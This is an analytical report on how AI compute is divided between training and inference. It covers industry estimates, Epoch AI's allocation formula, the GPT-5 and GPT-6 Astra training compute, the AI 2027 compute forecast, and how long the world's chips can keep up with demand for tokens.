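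Cloud customers use another large part. Epoch AI's medians imply that Google Cloud devoted about 1.1 million H100e to outside customers and to models that DeepMind didn't make. Anthropic used some of those chips, so they are already counted in the five labs' total. Smaller developers also train and run their own language models, and many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other users work on images, sound, biology and robotics. Epoch AI lists these as likely uses but doesn't estimate how much of the remainder goes to each.

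No one has measured how much of this other work is training and how much is inference, either. If the five labs divided their compute evenly between R&D and inference, each use would take about 19% of the world total. The other 62% could be all training or all inference, so inference could take anything from 19% to 81% of the world's compute. For inference to reach two thirds, about three quarters of the compute outside the labs would have to go to inference. That is a plausible guess, because a company that downloads an open-weight model can skip most of the training.

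### Why the industry figures disagree

The consulting firm Deloitte predicts that inference will account for two thirds of all compute in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. Deloitte took these numbers from an article that the World Economic Forum published on January 3, 2025, so the values for 2025 and 2026 were forecasts. Deloitte doesn't specify whether "compute" means arithmetic, chip time or money. It also expects sales of chips designed for inference to exceed $50 billion in 2026, compared with at least $200 billion for more general AI chips. Most inference would then run on chips that can also train models, and it's impossible to tell from chip sales how buyers use them.

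A second estimate that puts inference ahead of training is based on what customers pay. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) covers managed platforms, on which a provider runs the hardware and software for its customers. In 2025, inference brought in $23.1 billion on these platforms, or 58.6% of the total, and training brought in $16.3 billion. Platform revenue excludes work such as Google's training of Gemini on its own TPUs, because no sale takes place.

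The price of inference also includes the provider's profit, which makes inference's share of compute look larger when it is measured by price. According to Anthropic's accounts for 2025, inference was 40% of its compute spending ($2.7 billion out of $6.8 billion). An analyst who instead compared the $4.5 billion that customers paid with the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D compute would put inference at 52%, although the chips did the same work.

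The market research firm TrendForce expects high-end training servers to make up about 55% of the AI servers shipped in 2026, according to EMSNow's *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* (2026). The forecast covers only one year's new servers, counted by type, and buyers can use "training" servers for inference. It also leaves out ordinary servers, although TrendForce (2026) reports that the growth of inference is raising demand for those too.

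In the same forecast, TrendForce expects the five largest North American cloud companies to increase their "training computing power" by 56% in 2026 and their "inference computing power" by 122%. TrendForce rated the same Nvidia racks twice, by their speed on 16-bit numbers for training and on 4-bit numbers for inference. Nvidia's newer racks have improved more at 4-bit than at 16-bit arithmetic, so the inference rating grows faster even if the companies don't change how they use the machines.

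*Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026), from the market research firm ABI Research, forecasts that inference will overtake training in power use only by 2033, a later date than Deloitte's. The two dates can't be compared, because ABI Research's forecast probably covers a narrower market, perhaps the independent companies that run models for businesses, which are the subject of the article. It puts inference at 2 gigawatts in 2026 and 46 gigawatts in 2035, and the 2026 figure is too low for a world total. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute for inference. At OpenAI's average of about 1,100 watts per H100e, the 16 million H100e then in operation worldwide would have drawn around 18 gigawatts, so 2 gigawatts would make inference only about a ninth of world use.

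| Source | What it counts | Whose compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Dollars spent on cloud compute | OpenAI, 2025 | About half inference |
| Downing | Dollars of compute expense | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than a third for customers |
| Deloitte | Workloads, in no stated unit | World, 2026 | Two thirds inference |
| Futurum Group | Dollars paid for managed platforms | Platform customers worldwide, 2025 | 58.6% inference |
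| EMSNow | AI servers shipped, by type | World, 2026 | About 55% training servers |
| ABI Research | Gigawatts of power | Not stated | Inference larger by 2033 |

Even for a single fleet, the split between training and inference depends on whether it is measured in chips, arithmetic or money. Suppose a lab divides its chips evenly between the two, and the training chips run at 25% of their peak speed and the inference chips at 10%. Inference would then use 50% of the chips but do only 29% of the arithmetic. If the lab served its users on older, cheaper chips, inference would also account for less than half of the spending.

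Chip time is the most useful of these measures for judging whether chips are scarce, because a chip that is waiting for memory is still unavailable for other work. Spending by developers comes closest to measuring it. Server shipments are better for estimating what factories have to produce, and platform revenue is better for estimating what customers will pay for.

### What outsiders can't see

Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the two developers have accounted for this work differently. Anthropic pays for the chips and counts all of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that such work made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Until 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, and it counted only 20% of the revenue. OpenAI's compute total probably leaves out those chips, and including them might raise it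 by as much as 25%. With the full 25% added, inference would have taken about 60% of the compute behind OpenAI's models in 2025 instead of half.

Microsoft's chips could be left out because OpenAI probably couldn't have reassigned them to its researchers, and after a new agreement in April 2026 it no longer receives a share of the revenue from them. But the chips were running OpenAI's models, so any estimate of the world's demand for inference needs to count them somewhere.

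Google and Meta don't publish this split for their AI labs. Alphabet reports a cost category called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mostly of shared AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's R&D expenses were $19 billion that year, which suggests research on a similar scale, but this is only a rough comparison because Alphabet's category also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google pays much less for its own TPUs than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's chips. For Chinese developers, there is little public information beyond the financial accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only the largest American labs.

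Developers' use of their own models is harder still to classify. When a lab uses its model to write code for the next one or to generate artificial training data, the chips perform inference, but the purpose is R&D. Serving free users is also hard to classify, because the lab earns nothing directly from it. A company can reasonably count such work as research, serving users or general expenses, so two labs with identical workloads could report quite different splits.

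## How should a developer divide its chips between training and inference?

A developer can improve a model's answers by using more compute to train it or more each time it runs. Each can partly replace the other, so for any given level of performance, some split between them minimizes total compute. Given the trade-offs researchers have measured, that split is roughly even. The calculation leaves out experiments, competition over release dates and errors in forecasting demand, all of which affect how labs divide their chips in practice.

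### Two routes to the same performance

Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a smaller model needs less compute to run. A developer can make up for the smaller size by training the model on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla results led to a rule of thumb that about 20 training tokens per parameter give the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Researchers call using more tokens than that "overtraining", although developers do it on purpose. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, almost 290 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma-7B on about 860 per parameter. Developers can also prune a model, which means removing the parameters that matter least and retraining the rest.

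Extra compute at inference can replace some training. A model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, look things up on the web, or search through many moves, as game-playing programs do. A developer can also sample the model repeatedly and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 20 independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 88% of the time. Repeated sampling helps only if someone can identify the correct answer, for example by running a program's tests.

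### Deriving the best split

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* started from the apparent coincidence that a year of OpenAI's inference took about as much compute as training one large model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training large models on about 10 trillion tokens. Each token takes three times as much compute in training as in inference, so training one model took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

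To see why that might happen, let T be the compute for training a model and I the compute for all of its inference. Suppose that multiplying T by 10^k lets the developer divide I by 10 with no loss of performance. All equally good combinations then satisfy:

- T × I^k = constant

Near any such combination, raising T by k% lowers I by about 1%. The change costs k% of T and saves 1% of I, so it is worth making until the two amounts are equal:

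- I = k × T

Training's share of the total is then 1/(1 + k).

When k = 1, using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference by nine tenths, and the total is lowest when the two are equal. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each, which would cut its total from 101 to 20.

With k = 0.5, a lab needs only about three times the training compute to cut inference compute by nine tenths, so training should get two thirds of the total. In Epoch AI's example, a lab starts with 150 units of compute on each. Shifting to 188.8 units of training and 94.6 of inference lowers the total from 300 to 283.4, almost exactly the minimum. The even split uses only about 6% more compute than the best one, so a lab doesn't need to know k precisely.

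Epoch AI writes the exchange rate as β factors of ten of training for α factors of ten of inference, so k is β/α. Its proof gives the same result. One exponent in the published derivative lacks a minus sign, but the error doesn't change the derivative's value at the point where Epoch AI evaluates it.

The number of queries changes the total cost but not the split. Performance depends on T and on the compute spent per query, which is I/Q for Q queries. The condition for equal performance becomes:

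- T × I^k = constant × Q^k

A larger Q raises the right-hand side but doesn't change I = k × T. Suppose k = 1 and a lab has planned to use 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference. If it then expected a hundred times as many queries, it could keep the same model and use 10 units for training and 1,000 for inference. It would do better to use 100 units for each, with a tenth of the inference compute per query. The total would then rise only tenfold, from 20 to 200 units.

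The rule also applies to money and chip time. If an inference FLOP takes p times as much of either as a training FLOP, the combination that uses the least has p × I = k × T, so inference takes k times as much as training. With k = 1, a lab should give each use half of its chip time, even if the inference chips do much less arithmetic because they are waiting for memory.

### How far the exchange rates hold

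Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published in 2023, estimated exchange rates for several techniques. The last two columns of this table apply the formula to those estimates:

| Technique | Training, factors of ten | Inference, factors of ten | k | Best share for inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Pruning, largest models tested | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 41% |
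| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | 0.7 | 41% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Tree search in the board game Hex, weak play | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 38% |
| Tree search in Hex, strong play | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 59% |

Although the techniques differ a lot, the best share of compute for inference stays between a third and two thirds. For the best split to give one use more than ten times as much compute as the other, k would have to be below 0.1 or above 10.

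Each rate holds only over a limited range. With overtraining, a developer can shrink a model to a fifth of its size for about 16 times the training compute, which means training it on about 80 times as much text. Shrinking it further takes disproportionately more compute. In Hex, the trade-off disappears as the program approaches perfect play. The row for easy checking is based mainly on programming problems and a long extrapolation, and Epoch AI has little confidence in it. Combining techniques usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because many work in the same way.

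*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a similar rate for reasoning models on GPQA-diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. This is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though MIRI gives 1.4. Inference compute may have risen less than 14-fold, since models with less training compute are often smaller and use less compute per token.

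A developer's plans for inference should also affect how it trains a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 106 small models. Each had the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts at each problem. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters got about 27 attempts and succeeded 50% of the time. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule used the same training compute but had 455 million parameters, so it got about two attempts and succeeded 27% of the time.

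The overtrained models did best on all eight tasks, and again on the three that Roberts and colleagues repeated after fine-tuning. But an attempt counted as a success if any of the samples was correct, which overstates the benefit of repeated sampling on tasks where answers are hard to check. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks even the best models almost always failed.

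Epoch AI thinks that if the even split fails, the most likely reason is that the known trade-offs "run out of steam". A lab may have already made its model as small as overtraining and pruning allow, with inference still making up most of its costs. More training would then save it little, even if it should train more under the formula.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares inference with training one model, but most R&D compute goes to experiments and other work outside final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 3.6 times as much on inference as on the final runs of its released models, but only about a third as much as on all R&D. By the formula, it spent too little on training if only final runs count and too much if all R&D counts. Neither comparison is quite right, because an experiment can produce a method that improves every later model, so a lab can't judge the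 experiment's value by one model's inference bill. For the same reason, OpenAI's roughly equal split between R&D and inference in 2025 is weak evidence that it was following a rule like this.

Improving methods and competition also limit how long a lab can train a model. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that a long training run misses the improvements in methods that researchers find while it is under way. The faster methods improve, the more a developer gains by ending a run early and starting a new one. A lab may also lose customers to a rival's new release while it is still training a model that would be cheaper to serve.

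A lab also has to choose T before it knows how many people will use the model. Suppose k = 1 and the lab plans to use 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference, but demand turns out ten times higher. Serving everyone would take 100 units of inference, for a total of 110, compared with about 64 (32 + 32) if the lab had foreseen the demand. If it has only enough chips for the planned 20 units, it can serve a tenth of requests until more chips arrive, unless it interrupts other work. Training a smaller replacement model would take months.

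When compute is short, labs also choose among products. In April 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had to concentrate its compute on next-generation models and automated researchers, though he said he still loved Sora, its video generator. *GPT 6*, a collection of statements about that model, quotes the explanation: "It's always about compute."

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The trade-off between training and inference compute can change quickly, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Each generation of GPT before it used around 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

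Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in training compute to better post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then improves its behaviour and problem-solving, in reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million and get the same result.

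GPT-4.5 had also disappointed people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or scaled them up until GPT-5 had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. But post-training a larger model takes more time and more compute for testing, and it needs tasks and data that OpenAI may not have had. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could in the time available. Cheaper inference may have been another reason to choose a smaller model, but Epoch AI is unsure how much it mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and used it to teach a small one.

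OpenAI's R&D budget grew in 2025 even though its training runs were smaller. Some of the saving in pretraining was offset by more inference, because reasoning models produce longer outputs.

### What is known of the 2026 models

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Post-training had taken little compute to expand because it started so small, but at the rate it was growing, it would soon make up a large part of total training compute. GPT-6 would then probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

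That forecast seems to have been right. Training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Our World in Data reported on December 2, 2026. That is the most of any model with an estimate, and it is close to the 10^27 FLOP that Transformer calculated for GPT-5 if it had followed the earlier pattern. These totals include both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so one of them may have used more.

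Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with at most 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and many with considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One commenter replied that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

GPT-6 Astra therefore used at least nine times as much training compute as a typical Claude model. With k = 1 and equal performance, the best amount of training compute rises with the square root of the number of queries, so heavier use alone would justify a ninefold gap only if GPT-6 Astra served 81 times as many queries. Differences in methods and in the models' quality probably explain more of the gap than heavier use does.

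OpenAI has also published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures fit Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5, so nearly all the progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before.

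OpenAI was thus getting more from pretraining again, but the data don't show whether the gain came from more compute or better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity at once. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when publishing Anthropic's own curve, that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Loss therefore can't show how a lab divides its compute between pretraining and post-training.

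### Inference that serves development

Labs also run models for their own purposes, such as generating artificial training data, which can take more compute than the training itself. Dean (2025) guessed in *Compute Forecast* that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 16 tokens for every one good enough to keep. Generating 16 tokens takes 32 FLOP per parameter. Training a model of the same size once on the token that is kept takes 6 FLOP per parameter, so inference would use more than five sixths of the combined compute.

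In the formula, this work belongs in T, because a lab does it once for each model and the amount doesn't grow with the number of users. But it's hard to decide exactly what T should include. For example, Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a large model that wrote its data.

A second internal use is helping researchers, for example by writing code and running experiments. This demand depends on the lab's staff and projects, so it can grow even when sales don't. It may also call for a different balance between training and inference. A lab serving millions of users has a strong reason to keep the cost of each answer low, but it can use far more compute per answer on a few difficult research problems. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, on some tasks, this extra compute can make a model perform as well as one trained with about 100 times as much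 compute.

AI developers' internal use of their models was growing fast in 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) described OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. If METR's estimate is roughly right, chips that run Claude for Anthropic's researchers may improve the next model more than they would in a longer training run.

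### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean wrote the compute forecast in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The forecast projects how a leading company would divide its compute, using OpenAI as the example. Dean called this projection "a best guess not an informed forecast".

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
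| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Experiments grow so much in 2027 because Dean expected AI to make research labour abundant, so compute for testing ideas would be scarcer. Running the AI researchers takes only 6%, since running more of them would take chips away from their experiments.

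Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, more than the 30% Dean projected. Anthropic's share was closer to the projection, at less than a third in the first half of 2026. Dean probably also projected too little for experiments, since R&D other than final training runs took two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Part of this gap is due to definitions, because Dean's 40% for training includes attempts at models that OpenAI might never release.

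The forecast was more accurate on total supply. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million. Dean projected a 9% share for the leading company in late 2025, slightly below the 10% to 15% that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. Spending has risen faster than Dean expected. For 2026, Dean projected that the leading company would spend $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another, but OpenAI has committed about $50 billion. Anthropic was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

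Training runs, however, have been smaller than projected. Dean expected the leading company to finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months later, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about a quarter of that. OpenAI may have larger models that it hasn't released. If it doesn't, it used more of its chips for experiments, data generation and serving customers than Dean expected, and fewer for its largest training runs.

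## How fast is demand growing, and can the world's chips serve it?

In early 2026 the world's newest AI chips could probably have generated all the text people were requesting from AI models, if most requests were short and the models were moderate in size. Long requests, such as those from coding agents, use up capacity much faster. How long any spare capacity lasts depends on how much faster demand grows than supply. In spring 2026 demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, but figures from the autumn suggest a smaller gap.

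### A model of one rack

In its May 2026 article on a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world could generate. It assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 was running the same model, Kimi K2.6. These Blackwell-generation chips fill 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 of GB300s, with 72 chips in each rack. Together, the about 3.4 million chips have roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

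Epoch AI considered three lengths of request, each with 1,000 tokens of output. An input of 8,000 tokens represents general use, since requests average about 6,000 on OpenRouter, a service that routes them to many companies' models. Requests from coding agents average about 25,000, and a long coding session can reach 128,000 or more. Epoch AI also required that every user receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the speed of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the time.

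For both prefill and decode, the model compares two times and takes the longer one:

- arithmetic time = operations ÷ operations per second
- data time = bytes to move ÷ bytes per second

A GB200 rack can perform 720 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second and move 576 terabytes per second to and from memory. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so prefill on 8,000 tokens requires 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 operations, which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds. Attention adds about 0.3 milliseconds. In decode, the rack has to read 500 gigabytes of parameters for each new token, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, or 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens, whether the batch contains one user or a thousand. Reading the key-value caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds for each user.

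The article gives the arithmetic for decode as 0.3 milliseconds per request in one place and 0.5 in another. Suppose the higher figure is right and the rack works on the next batch's prefill while it decodes. For a batch of B users, the times are then:

- arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds
- data time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

With 100 users, the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, both times are 1.3 seconds and the rack generates 667,000. More users don't raise the output further, because the arithmetic time grows in proportion. With the lower figure for decode, the maximum is about 770,000 tokens a second, with about 1,090 users. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which handles attention separately, gives 610,000 in one passage and 640,000 in another. These differences are smaller than the correction for how real hardware performs.

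The model also includes speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. If the main model accepts enough guesses to produce three tokens per pass, it reads its parameters a third as often. The data time falls to about 290 + 0.17 × B milliseconds, and the rack reaches its maximum with around 220 users instead of 869. This lets an operator get close to the maximum with smaller batches, which means faster replies. Speculative decoding doesn't raise the maximum, because arithmetic is the limit there.

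### From one rack to the world

A busy rack's output is limited mainly by how fast it does arithmetic. Real systems reach 65% of peak speed, which cuts the output from 640,000 to 416,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI also estimated a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token from the benchmark runs, which reduces the output further to about 400,000. That is enough for about 11,400 simultaneous users at 35 tokens a second each.

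That figure is partly an extrapolation. Before the correction, the model overestimated the benchmark results by a factor of five on average, though it was more accurate at high output. The largest tests of Kimi models also used far fewer chips than a full rack.

A GB300 rack does four-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as a GB200 rack, so it should generate about 600,000 tokens a second. The world total is then:

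- GB200: 27,000 racks × 400,000 = 10.8 billion tokens a second
- GB300: 21,000 racks × 600,000 = 12.6 billion tokens a second

The sum is about 23 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to 20 billion.

Long requests reduce this total sharply. The arithmetic for the parameters grows in proportion to the input, but attention in prefill grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000. The parameter arithmetic therefore rises from 0.7 to 11 milliseconds, while attention rises from about 0.3 to 74. Repeating the calculation for each length, with the same correction for real hardware, gives results close to the published ones:

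| Input tokens per request | Arithmetic per request at peak speed | Output tokens per second, one GB200 rack | World total, recomputed | World total, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.3–1.5 milliseconds | 400,000 | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | about 6 milliseconds | 112,000 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | about 90 milliseconds | 7,300 | 430 million | 500 million |

If each person or agent uses 35 tokens a second, 20 billion tokens a second would supply about 570 million of them at once, while 500 million tokens a second would supply only about 14 million. According to an Epoch AI report that Stewart summarised in October 2026, up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models.

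The estimate for the longest requests is probably too low. Epoch AI treated all the input in each request as new, but most of what an agent sends is conversation that the chips have already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for long agent sessions, reports that such sessions now dominate inference traffic. In its tests, more than 95% of the input was already in the key-value cache. If only 5% of a 128,000-token input is new, the time spent on arithmetic per request falls from about 90 milliseconds to about 10, and reading the cache during decode becomes the main limit. By Epoch AI's formulas, a rack could then generate roughly four or five times as many tokens.

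That gain requires storing the caches while an agent waits, for example for a software test to finish. A cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. Once the model is loaded, a GB200 rack has room in its fast memory for about 2,900 such caches. Caching therefore greatly reduces the arithmetic that agents' work requires but increases the memory it needs.

### How much text are people asking for?

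One way to estimate demand is to count the tokens companies process. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. That is roughly four times Google's own count. Epoch AI compared this total with its capacity estimates and concluded that the Blackwell chips could serve all of it with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium requests.

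This comparison understates spare capacity, because the traffic figure almost certainly includes input tokens while the capacity figures count only output. With input included, the racks in the table could process about 180 billion tokens a second for short requests, 156 billion for medium ones and 65 billion for the longest. Measured traffic was about 3% to 8% of this estimated capacity. Real fleets had much less to spare, since they also had to train models, run larger ones and handle peak hours.

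Counting existing traffic also misses people who would use more if they could. To estimate potential demand, Epoch AI looked at two companies whose engineers use AI heavily:

- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If each request had 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.
- Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Kimi K2.6's prices, that buys about 25 million output tokens.

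The world has around 30 million software engineers. In a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow, 47% of developers used AI every day. If the same share applies worldwide, that is about 14 million engineers. They would need about 160 million output tokens a second if they all used AI as heavily as Meta's staff, or 4 billion if they all used it up to Apple's limit. Epoch AI gives the range as 200 million to 4 billion.

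The upper figure is hard to take as a forecast. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, they would spend more than $1 trillion a year. Apple's $300 is also a maximum. On Claude Opus 4.7, it would buy only about 5 million output tokens, which would lower the world total to around 800 million a second. But the calculation leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer.

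### How long would spare capacity last?

Both the Google and the Exponential View counts had been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the total arithmetic speed of the world's chips was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and their total memory speed by a factor of 4.1. It used 3.4 as the growth rate for inference capacity, because the slower-growing input sets the limit in the long run.

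If capacity starts out at M times demand, the time until demand catches up is:

- years = log(M) ÷ log(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

Capacity for short requests was 20 billion tokens a second, five times the upper estimate of demand. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in log(5) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4), or 1.5 years. Counting from the end of 2025, the date of the chip figures, that would be by mid-2027.

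But the demand figures for engineers assume inputs of 25,000 tokens, so they should be compared with the capacity estimate of 6 billion. That is only 1.5 times the upper estimate of demand, a margin that lasts four or five months. It is 30 times the lower estimate, 200 million, and that margin lasts more than three years. For the longest requests, capacity was already only an eighth of the upper estimate of demand. The model therefore allows for a shortage that had already begun or one that arrives in 2029. Epoch AI judged that a shortage was probably near, particularly for long requests, but stressed how uncertain the figures were.

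### Newer counts of tokens and chips

Figures from late 2026 show slower growth in one large part of the market. Customers who connected their software directly to Google's models used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later they used nearly 32 billion, about 4.6 times as many, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Use grew 40% in the latest three months, a rate that would multiply it by 3.8 if it continued for a year.

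This count leaves out Google Search and the Gemini app, so it could have grown at a different rate from Google's total. More importantly, it measures the tokens that Google supplied, and when chips are short, supply can grow only as fast as capacity. Slower growth could therefore mean either that demand was weakening or that a chip shortage had begun to limit how many tokens Google could serve.

The supply figures have changed too. In the latest year of data, 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, less than the 3.4-fold that Epoch AI had assumed in May, while capacity for agents' workloads grew 4.6-fold by Li's index. The next table shows how long a fivefold margin would last with different combinations of these rates:

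| Demand growth per year | Supply grows 2.6× | Supply grows 3.4× | Supply grows 4.6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 14 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| 4.6× | 34 months | more than 5 years | no end |

In the bottom right corner, demand and supply grow at the same rate and the margin never shrinks. A better estimate of growth would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than a better estimate of present capacity. Doubling the initial margin from five to ten would add only about eight months at Epoch AI's original rates.

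### Why the growth of supply may slow

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's data on chip production. Growth in sales has slowed. The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI research reported by Stewart. Because the stock is mostly the sum of past sales, its growth will also settle towards 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

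Some evidence points to a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

Shipments of Google's chips were meanwhile growing much faster. Broadcom, which supplies most of them, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. That quarter's shipments were equal to about a tenth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

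Over longer periods, growth has come from both more chips and better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the number of chips in the leading machines and the performance of each chip had both risen about 1.6-fold a year, which together made the machines about 2.5 times as powerful each year. Better chips can therefore raise the world's capacity even if chip production doesn't rise, though operators have to replace or add hardware to benefit.

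### What the capacity model leaves out

Epoch AI counted only Blackwell racks, which had about 40% of the world's computing power, and assumed they were all running inference. Including every other chip would multiply capacity by 2.5 if those chips were equally good at inference. But training and research occupy a large share of the chips, and the evidence on present use is consistent with inference taking anywhere from 19% to 81% of the world's compute. Adjusting for both factors changes the estimate from 20 billion tokens a second to roughly 10 to 40 billion.

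Older chips would probably contribute less than their share, because many lack fast four-bit arithmetic or have slower memory. The model also counts every rack sold by December 2025 as running, although operators take time to install them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the chips it tracked would draw more than 10 gigawatts, excluding servers and cooling, so they can't all run until enough power is available.

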